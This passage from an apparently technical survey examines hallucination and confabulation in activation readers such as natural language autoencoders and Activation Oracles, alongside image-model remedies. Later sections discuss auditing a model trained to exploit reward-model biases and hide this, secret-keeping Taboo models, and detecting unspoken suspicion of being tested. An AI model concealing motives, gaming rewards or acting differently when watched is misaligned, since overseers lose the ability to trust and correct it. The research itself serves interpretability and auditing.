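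the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the question leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer and the image reduces this to 0.4, ignoring the image costs only 0.1 bits per answer. The data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training determines what the model should do with one.

One remedy is to show each training question four times: with its own image, with a blank image, with a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and with an unrelated image. In the last three cases, the correct response is to decline to answer. An earlier stage trains the projector to match questions with their images. On held-out questions with an invalid image, the share of answers that treated the image as valid fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent across 15 training runs on ten models. None of these errors remained for blank images,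 and most of those left involved wrong images of the same kind.

Generic refusal training did not produce this effect, so it seems to come from the mismatched images. The drawback is that models sometimes decline when the image is valid. For one model, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25 percent across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

Preference optimization instead trains on pairs of answers. Khayatan and colleagues pair an answer that fits the image with one that accepts a false assumption, and train the model with a version of DPO that gives more weight to informative pairs. They report fewer errors of the targeted kind and equal or better performance on other benchmarks. A model could score well on false assumptions by denying everything, so results on objects that are present matter just as much.

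### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding changes how the model picks each word and needs no training. The model computes its scores for the next word twice, once with the real image $v$ and once with a distorted image $v'$. The method raises the first set of scores and subtracts the second:

$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\, s(y \mid v) - \alpha\, s(y \mid v')$$

Here $y$ is a candidate word and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ren and colleagues leave the image out instead of distorting it. In one of their examples, the picture shows Snow White with only six dwarfs, and LLaVA-1.5-13B answers "seven" with or without the image. The scores below are invented and use $\alpha = 1$.

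| Word | With image | Without image | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| six | 2.6 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

If these are the only candidates, the probability of "six" rises from 40 to 80 percent. The image had raised the score of "six" considerably, but not enough to outweigh the prior.

The same arithmetic can introduce errors when the prior is right. If a picture of seven dwarfs with one half hidden gave the same scores, the method would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The method also cannot help if the encoder missed the detail, because the two sets of scores then don't differ in a useful way.

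Ren and colleagues improved accuracy on POPE by up to 6.5 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and up to 7.2 for Qwen-VL-7B. These are old models on an overused benchmark, and if a model says "yes" too readily, subtracting that tendency may only shift its threshold for saying "yes". They also propose a version that sets $\alpha$ higher when the two outputs are more alike. At the average divergences they report for wrong and right answers, their formula gives $\alpha$ of about 1.59 and 1.45, so $\alpha$ barely differs between the two. A related method in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did much better than competing methods on MMHal-Bench but had mixed results elsewhere.

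### Checks for a reader of any inserted vector

These experiments suggest three checks for any model that takes vectors as input, including an activation reader. The easiest is to remove the vector and leave the prompt unchanged. The reader should then decline to answer, and any accuracy that remains is a baseline to subtract from its normal score. Passing this check is not enough, because a reader can learn to recognize an empty input. Ahmed and colleagues' models learned to do this but still made mistakes on mismatched images.

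The second check is to swap the vector for another of the same kind, such as one from another patient's X-ray or an activation from a similar conversation. The answer should change wherever the two sources differ. An unrelated replacement makes the check too easy, because the model reading the vector can pass by detecting only the general subject.

The last check is to ask about things that are absent but plausible, first with a neutral question and then with one that assumes they are present. The test also needs about as many questions about things that are present, since a reader that says everything is absent would otherwise get a perfect score.

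## When activation readers make things up

An activation reader confabulates when it produces a fluent claim that the activation does not support. Researchers usually check a reader's claims against the target model's input text. This check catches invented quotations, but it can't show whether a claim about what the model was planning to write is true.

### One description, claim by claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and ran their NLA on the activation at the line break after it. The table sorts the main claims in the NLA's description by whether the prompt supports them.

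| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text is light, humorous verse | Supported |
| Someone grabs a carrot | Supported |
| The activation comes from a line break | Supported |
| The poem has the header "Foolish poetry!" | Unsupported |
| Someone asks for help with the rhymes | Unsupported |
| Another line mentions a white jacket | Unsupported |
| The word before the line break is "rabbit" | Unsupported |
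| The next line will reveal that the character is a rabbit | Uncheckable from the prompt |

An auditor would care most about the last claim, because it concerns a plan. To test it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

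This supports the claim about the plan but doesn't prove it. The steering worked only about half the time, and the researchers concede that it may simply have promoted the word "mouse".

### How often the descriptions are wrong

The couplet is fairly typical. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, on ordinary text, 64 percent of the same NLA's claims about a theme fit the text, compared with 28 percent of its claims about a named person or thing and 24 percent about a detail.

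The false claims mostly fit the theme of the text. For a text about a dynasty, the NLA may name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. One explanation included the false claim that a text on Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. Such a claim may be less wrong about the activation than about the text. A model processing a text about Korean records might well represent that title as likely to come up, and then the NLA's only mistake would be to claim that the title was in the text. The measured error rates can't distinguish this case from pure invention.

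*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the NLAs' assertions contradicted the text or had no support in it, and these assertions took up more than half of the average description. The count excludes claims about future text or hidden computation, which a judge can't check.

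The same descriptions were still useful. A judge shown only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. In a harder test on NLAs that Lek and colleagues had retrained, the judge answered a question that had different answers in two similar texts, such as who lent a book to whom. The description typically raised the probability of the right answer from 50 percent to between 68 and 82 percent.

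Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude NLAs, but it rose when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models. Zhang and Turner also saw accuracy fall. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction quality and an index of confabulation. But half of that index counts writing defects, which roughly doubled or more, while the share of unsupported assertions rose by at most 11 percentage points. Any two quantities that rise during training will also correlate. Still, none of these experiments gives a reason to expect that more training of the usual kind would fix the problem.

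### Which claims deserve more trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. The claims it made at the final token were more often true if they had also appeared at earlier ones.

Recurring claims in the NLA's descriptions helped the researchers explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, and hardly ever mentioned unrelated languages. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated answers. A recurring claim can still be wrong, though. Neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same NLA describes them all, so it may repeat a mistake.

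The reconstructor provides another check. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one. The results for individual texts were too noisy to judge a single claim.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a more demanding test. The reconstructor compared an activation with the NLA's description of it and with descriptions of other activations, and the correct description matched better in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim written into it, the original matched better only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hardly distinguishable from chance.

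The test favours the reconstructor in one way, because the reconstructor can use the true activation, which a human reader can't interpret. But the test treats the NLA's original description as true. If most of the details in that description were already false, some edits only replaced one false claim with another, and no checker could be expected to notice those edits.

### How a question invites an invented answer

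Activation Oracles (AOs) answer questions, which gives them another way to make errors. When asked to explain an answer about bypassing electronic locks, one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' AOs invented an unrelated reason, claiming that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. Small changes in wording, such as asking "Why did the assistant answer with this?" instead of whether the assistant had ethical concerns, moved these AOs' scores by up to 10 points.

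A question indicates what kind of answer is expected, so an activation reader can produce the sort of answer that usually follows it even when the activation doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The reader's training does little to discourage this. For example, asking for the assistant's reason presupposes that it had one, much as asking about the logo on a cap presupposes that there is a cap.

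In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) report this in the Taboo game, which had 20 possible secret words. Almost every wrong answer named none of the 20. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often copying a word from the question.

Bauer and colleagues found that AOs based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for flattery in a model's reasoning, the original AO was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a flattering case above a non-flattering one 83 percent of the time. The AO had picked up useful information, but its tendency to answer "No" hid it.

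For the same reason, an unprompted claim is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. Suppose an NLA mentions Russian in 30 percent of its descriptions of activations that encode it, and in 0.1 percent of its descriptions of activations that don't. A mention then multiplies the odds that the activations encode Russian by 300. Suppose an AO, asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, answers yes 90 percent of the time when it does and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't. A yes then multiplies the odds by only 3. These numbers are invented, but they also show the drawback of not asking, since the NLA would fail to mention Russian in 70 percent of its descriptions of activations that encode it.

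### Causes shared with image models, and one that is new

Activation readers hallucinate for reasons similar to those in image models. The activation may lack the information, just as an image encoder may miss a detail. The insertion may be too weak, and Bauer and colleagues reduced invented details by doubling its strength. The reader may also have the information but not put it into words. When the oracles in the Taboo game gave a wrong answer, Torrielli and colleagues had them score the 20 candidate words, and the top-scoring word was right in a third to a half of these cases. Finally, the language prior supplies answers such as "secret".

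Unlike ordinary image captioning, NLA training can reward a false detail because it helps the reconstructor. In one example from Lek and colleagues, the text identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they indicate to the reconstructor that the text has just revealed a person's real name. The ending of "Ellzell" may also preserve part of "Grizzell".

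Lek and colleagues also show how the reward's reliance on averages lets it ignore a true statement. If the activation and the estimate both have length 1, the lowest expected error after a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two directions, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the true statement earns nothing.

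Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. Knowing that the direction is horizontal then helps the reconstructor. The table shows the percentage of assertions that contradicted the text or had no support in it.

| Target model | Usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 | 72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78 | 61 |
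| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81 | 73 |

The descriptions remained about as useful on most tests, though predictions of how Qwen and Apertus would respond became slightly less accurate. Despite the improvement, most assertions still lacked support. The argument about averages explains why the usual reward misses some true statements, but it doesn't by itself explain why false ones remain. Lek and colleagues accept that the new reward may also favour unsupported wording, because it still measures only how well a description predicts the activation.

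### When training makes a reader blind to a word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that a reader can get worse when it trains on activations from the model an auditor suspects.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Each word had four players. Two gave hints and two refused to reveal anything, and within each pair, one was trained only on Taboo data and the other on an equal mix of Taboo and ordinary chat. They then trained a separate AO on the activations of each of the 20 players, and one more on those of the original model. The training texts and questions were the same for all the AOs.

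The table shows how often the AOs found the word hidden by players that gave hints and had trained only on Taboo data.

| The AO trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A player hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A player hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

With the players that refused, all the AOs did worse and the differences were smaller, but training on the matching player still gave no reliable advantage.

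The failure was specific to the word hidden by the player the AO was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained players that hid both "leaf" and "moon". An AO trained on a "leaf" player gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an AO trained on a "moon" player did the reverse.

The word was still present inside the AO. A linear probe on one of its late layers identified it far more often than chance (one in five). When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the trained changes from layers 18 to 23, the word's probability partly recovered. They conclude that the AO suppresses the word as it prepares its answer. But these AOs received activations at layer 18, much later than Karvonen and colleagues' AOs did, so layers 18 to 23 were also the first to process the activations. The problem may instead lie in how the AO takes in the activation.

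The AOs are probably blind to the word because a player trained only on Taboo carries a trace of its word in almost every activation, while none of the AO's training answers mention the word. The AO can then lower its loss by learning to ignore the trace. The failure is hard to notice because the blind AOs often remained confident and preferred a wrong word.

This may be an extreme case. The Taboo players that Karvonen and colleagues tested were trained on 90 percent ordinary chat, which probably leaves a less constant trace. As a partial counterexample, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, starting from that same model, and the NLA's mentions of the motive generally increased during training. The mentions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Naming the motive would have helped reconstruction if its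 trace was present only at some positions, but not if it was present everywhere. Until someone tests this, an auditor who trains a reader on the suspect model should also keep one trained on the original.

### Whether agreement works as a probability

A reader that guesses should give different answers when asked repeatedly, so one remedy is to keep an answer only when repeated samples agree on it. Bauer and colleagues tried this on the Taboo game. Without a filter, 46.6 percent of answers were right. When they took ten samples per item and required at least eight to agree, 94.3 percent of the answers they kept were right, but they kept answers for only 19.4 percent of the items. The filter kept about two in five of the correct answers.

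Torrielli and colleagues asked whether the level of agreement can serve as a probability. They took 20 samples per question, reported the most common answer, and used its share as the confidence. If 15 of the 20 samples say "blue", the confidence is 75 percent. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

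Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.1 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. An oracle that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence would have an ECE near zero, even though its confidence wouldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. So they also measured ranking, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Random confidences would give a ranking score of 0.5.

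The table gives the range over four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, each with 6,000 samples per method.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

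Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't work, since the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement between sampled answers ranks them fairly well, but how well it estimates the probability that an answer is correct depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The table uses a temperature of 1.0. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose it.

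An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such examples. The auditor can still inspect the answers with the most agreement first, but 75 percent agreement doesn't mean a 75 percent chance of being right. Agreement measures how often the AO gives the same answer, and a systematic error may recur as often as a correct answer. An AO that can't detect "leaf" could repeatedly give the same wrong word, although nobody seems to have tested the filter on such an AO.

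Scoring a list of candidates works best, but it always returns one of them, even if the model is hiding a word that isn't on the list, so it suits questions with a small, complete set of answers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an AO whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They presented the two words in both orders and averaged the difference between their scores across both orders to cancel a bias towards the word that came last.

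### Fewer invented names

AVPO, a method from Zhao and colleagues, produces much less made-up content. It first writes out the text, and a second model then answers from that text. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. The version called "AVPO before preference training" has been trained only to recover text.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
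| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 8% | 87% |
| AO | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% |

The rate was already low before preference training began, so the reward that penalizes wrong names can't be the main reason for it. A better explanation is that AVPO uses separate models for reading and answering. When a reader trained on questions is asked for a name, it supplies one, whereas AVPO's reader is never asked. If its text contains no name, the second model has none to report.

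Most of the benefit comes from leaving names out, since AVPO recovers fewer correct names than two of the three other readers. But when it gives a name, it is right about 23 percent of the time, compared with at most 9 percent for the others. An auditor may prefer this tradeoff because a missing name prompts further investigation, which a false name can misdirect.

### Removing or swapping the activation

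Blind controls can show whether a claim depends on the activation at all. In the Taboo experiments of Torrielli and colleagues, an oracle without activations would receive the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20 on average. All four oracles did much better, so their correct answers can't all be guesses.

Swapping the model while keeping the text fixed gives stronger evidence. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to three models, each hiding a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then applied the released NLAs, which had not been trained on these models. At positions where the text was the same for all three, the NLAs named the model's own word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another model's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. Only the activations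 differed, so the word must have come from them. The rest of each description could still be invented, because the test checks only one word.

### Image remedies still to try

Researchers have already applied several remedies for hallucination in image models to activation readers, including preference optimization, in AVPO, and stronger or richer input. Bauer and colleagues found that supplying more activations generally reduced hallucination. Their new training questions at first increased it, apparently because more specific answers contain more details that can be wrong.

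Training a reader to decline when its input is blank or mismatched appears to be untested. Researchers could easily pair a question about one text with an activation from another and train the reader to say that the activation doesn't show the answer. The hard part would be choosing the second text, because an unrelated one would make the mismatch too easy to spot and a very similar one might contain the answer.

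Contrastive decoding, which subtracts what a model would say without its input, also appears to be untested on trained readers. The closest precedent is the early method that scored each word by how far its probability fell without the activation. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for text models that can also abstain. At each step it combines three sets of scores:

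$$z = w_p z_p + w_c z_c + (1 - w_p - w_c)\,z_a$$

The model computes the scores $z_p$ from memory alone, $z_c$ from a prompt with the source text, and $z_a$ from a prompt with an instruction to abstain. The weights depend on how confident the model is with and without the source text. For an activation reader, $z_p$ could come from the question alone and $z_c$ from the question with the activation.

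Contrastive decoding might suppress answers such as "secret", which an AO can take from the question. It would probably do less for the false details in NLA descriptions. A name like "Tracy Ellzell" appears because of the activation, so removing the activation would make the name less likely, and contrastive decoding would therefore treat it as well supported.

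## Whether the reader reports the model's state or only the text it was reading

A captioning model succeeds if it recovers exactly what is in a photograph, but an activation reader that recovers only the text the target model was processing gives us no new information, because we already have that text. Such a reader can still be accurate and can even pass a swap test, since an activation from a different text leads to a different answer.

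Researchers call it text inversion when the reader recovers the text from the activation, then answers from that text as any language model would. Training encourages this, since 60 percent of an Activation Oracle's training examples ask for words near the activation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have a similar incentive. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It explained 64 percent of the variance in new activations from Qwen3-8B, compared with about 80 percent for an NLA that read activations from 12 positions. Copying the last 12 tokens would therefore earn most of the reward. That NLA's descriptions also shared runs of about 11 consecutive tokens with the text, compared with 3 for an ordinary NLA.

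### Privileged information

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Many tests use a looser standard, which requires only that the information is in the model and not in its input. Suppose a model has learned the biography of an invented person, Maria Silva, and now reads "My name is Maria Silva". Her favourite food is in the model but not in the input, so it meets the looser standard. It doesn't meet the stricter one if the model names the food when asked.

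*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes the idea precise. Let $\pi$ be one run of the target model, including its weights, its input and its computation, and let $A(\pi)$ be the set of claims that are true of that run. An observer who sees only $X$, such as the transcript, can be certain of the claims that hold in every run that would look the same:

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap_{\pi' : X(\pi') = x} A(\pi')$$

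Someone can tell from the transcript that the user asked about trademarks, but not that the model plans to refuse, because another model could read the same words without planning to. If they also have the activation, it can therefore make them more certain only about claims that the transcript leaves open.

However, this definition covers only certainty, and a good guesser can be right about many claims that the text doesn't settle. A reader therefore has to be compared with the best available guess from the text.

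### Tests that the text alone can solve

Li and colleagues made this comparison on six kinds of factual question that earlier papers had used to test activation readers. In one kind, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency. As a baseline, they gave the text and the question to the same language model without activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

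| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at layer 15 and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy answered 64 percent of the questions correctly too. Text inversion is enough to explain the LatentQA reader's score, so a high score on these questions is no evidence of privileged information, though the experiment doesn't prove that the reader works by inverting text.

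### Facts that exist only in the weights

To rule out text inversion, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin, a favourite food and a favourite board game. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The reader never saw this material, so it could not learn the attributes just by recovering a name from an activation.

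In the first version of the dataset, the attributes fit stereotypes about the names. The LatentQA reader named the correct country 72 percent of the time, and a model that had only the text and had never seen the biographies did so 36 percent of the time. These rates fell to 3 and 2 percent when Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero in a version with invented names and attributes. When the reader received activations from the target model trained on the shuffled facts, it still gave the stereotypical answers more often than the ones the target model had learned, so it was answering from its own knowledge of names.

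They also reversed the experiment by teaching the invented biographies only to the reader, not the target. A faithful reader should then be unable to recover the facts, but this one was right 27 percent of the time on average, about as often as when both models had learned them (24 percent). Guessing may account for part of both figures, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in the test where both models had learned the facts.

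A model that reads a person's name may not retrieve their favourite food, so the near-zero scores don't show that readers can never find such facts. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on a shuffled PersonaQA with 100 people. These models answered over 80 percent of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their knowledge depended on how the question was asked.

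Their Activation Oracles (AOs) still recovered some of it. When the AOs read activations from "My name is" followed by a name, accuracy on open models rose from about 5 percent with an untrained reader to about 14 percent with the full training mixture, and it was 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. Reconstructing the text would give only the name, and the AOs had never seen the biographies. Luck is also unlikely to explain this. A given attribute value often belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would be right about 3 to 5 percent of the time. The AOs therefore obtained information that was not in the text, although most of their answers were wrong and the target models would have given many of these facts if prompted.

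### Secrets and hidden motives

Tests on models trained to keep a secret come closer to meeting the stricter definition, because asking these models directly doesn't reveal the secret. AOs found the hidden Taboo word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B receives an instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. The model follows the instruction without mentioning it. The AO revealed the instruction 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the best earlier internal method.

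The Taboo result is stronger evidence because the Taboo word is only in the weights, while the base64 instruction is in the prompt, where anyone who recognizes the encoding can decode it. But prompting can sometimes reveal either secret. The best black-box method had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". AOs matched or beat black-box methods on only two of the three kinds of secret tested.

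Karvonen and colleagues also used subtraction to remove much of the text's influence. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt and gave the AO the difference between their activations. The AO correctly identified from a harmless prompt that one model's fine-tuning had involved risky financial advice. Its average score was 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the fine-tuning but not that anything was wrong with the model. An earlier method that also used activation differences scored the same.

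In an auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA helps to uncover a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier work by Marks and colleagues. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent wins if it establishes that the model knows its odd habits exploit documented biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. None of these agents could search the training data.

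A chocolate recipe doesn't mention the Oxford study, so text inversion can't explain the wins. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights also encoded the study. It might detect a recipe with chocolate and supply the rest from its own weights, as Li and colleagues' readers did with names. The auditor would still find out what the model had learned, since the copy learned it from the same training, but not whether the model was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe.

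One result suggests that the activation matters. NLAs trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. If the NLA's own knowledge were enough to produce the explanations, the layer should have made less difference. A better test would apply the same NLA to the original Haiku's activations while it reads the same recipes. If the NLA still mentioned the study, the information would be coming from the NLA.

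### Information that one reader misses and another finds

Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that Qwen3-8B can tell from a text but doesn't report when asked. They chose a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language, and removed documents that gave the answer away. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the document itself.

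That seems hard to explain by text inversion, since the recovered text should be no more useful than the original. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen given the same text, so the text contained a good deal of evidence that Qwen didn't use. Whether information is privileged therefore depends on which model reads the text, and an auditor with a stronger model may not need the activations.

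The NLA may also have learned from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the summaries used in the first stage of the NLA's training. These summaries may have taught it to point out clues that Qwen normally ignores. To check this, one could train a copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text instead of from activations, and compare how useful its descriptions and the NLA's are.

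### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. For each transcript, they had the NLA describe activations at 50 random positions in the model's response and counted it as showing suspicion if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports such signs in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and on 26 percent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

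A transcript counts as showing suspicion if the NLA mentions a test at any of 50 positions, so these rates are sensitive to rare errors. If an NLA wrongly mentions a test at one position in 1,000, about 5 percent of transcripts would be counted as showing suspicion from these errors alone, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. The rates can be compared with one another, but they aren't estimates of how often the model believed it was in a test.

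Nobody can observe that belief directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it:

- They compared test transcripts with ordinary use. More than 5 percent of transcripts showed suspicion on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced any.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise.
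- They steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector associated with being tested. The rate moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations.

Only the steering experiment keeps the prompt fixed. The other two change the text, so an NLA that only recovered the text would also mention tests more often when the text looked like a test. In one description from SWE-bench, the input is described as consistent with that benchmark's format, which anyone familiar with the benchmark could see from the text. Of 50 coding transcripts from ordinary use within Anthropic, two showed suspicion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

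Steering has a different weakness. When the researchers add the vector, the NLA may describe only what they added. Subtracting the vector is more informative, because a drop in the rate of mentions suggests that the original mentions depended on something in the model along that direction. Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief. A state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to all three changes as a belief would.

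An obvious baseline is to show the transcript to another copy of Opus and ask whether it comes from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking might also work, but they prefer the NLA because a model asked afterwards can draw new conclusions from the whole transcript and might not answer honestly. Those are good reasons not to treat the copy's answer as the truth, but the comparison would still show how much of the NLA's signal is available from the text.

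### Editing an explanation

Another way to check a description is to change it and see whether the model changes too. In the carrot couplet described earlier, the researchers used an edited description to steer Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" towards "mouse". If $\Delta$ is the reconstruction from the edited description minus the one from the original, they changed the model's activation $h$ at the line break to

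$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The "rabbit" endings disappeared once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, but the new rhyme succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus's rhyme, but it consistently changed Claude Haiku 3.5's rhyme at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

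The experiment shows that the words in a description correspond to directions that influence the output, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was true. The "mouse" direction worked even though Opus had never planned to write "mouse", so a direction can steer the model without being part of its plan. "Rabbit" is also easy to guess from a line in which someone grabs a carrot. To support the claim about planning, researchers could remove only the rabbit claim from the description and test whether this reduces "rabbit" endings more than removing an unrelated claim does, using steering vectors of the same length.

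In a second experiment, the researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus almost always gave an even one. They edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers are penalized and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit mentions only the penalty, not the desired answer, so this result is harder to explain as promoting a particular word.

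It is still a weak test of privileged information because the reward formula is in the prompt. Opus's preference for even numbers also depends on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the choice but point out that a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit just as a belief would.

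### The same words with a different state behind them

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tests AOs where the nearby words reveal little about the model's state. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of maths problems, each with one complete version and one missing necessary information. For example, one incomplete problem gives a swimming pool's area but not its length or width. They took 54 neutral phrases from Qwen3-32B's responses, such as "That means we only need to", which occur naturally in answers to both versions. They then asked the AO about the model's activations at these phrases.

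The words were identical in each pair, but one model had been given a complete problem and the other had not. The AO gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs. It never correctly identified what was missing, and when the problem was complete, it still reported missing information 59 percent of the time.

In another experiment, they asked the AO why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific. Roughly half of those remained after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They also changed the earlier reasoning in 15 examples, so that the model backtracked for a different reason but the words at the tested position stayed the same. Whenever the AO correctly updated its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before that position. For instance, its explanation changed from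 an algebraic identity to checking the last digit, but the text just before contained "units digit".

The AO could also answer from its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked whether Qwen was hiding information about politically sensitive events in China, the AO already knew the same facts because it had started as a copy of Qwen. On some prompts it revealed more without activations than with them. An unmodified copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well as the AO on most prompts.

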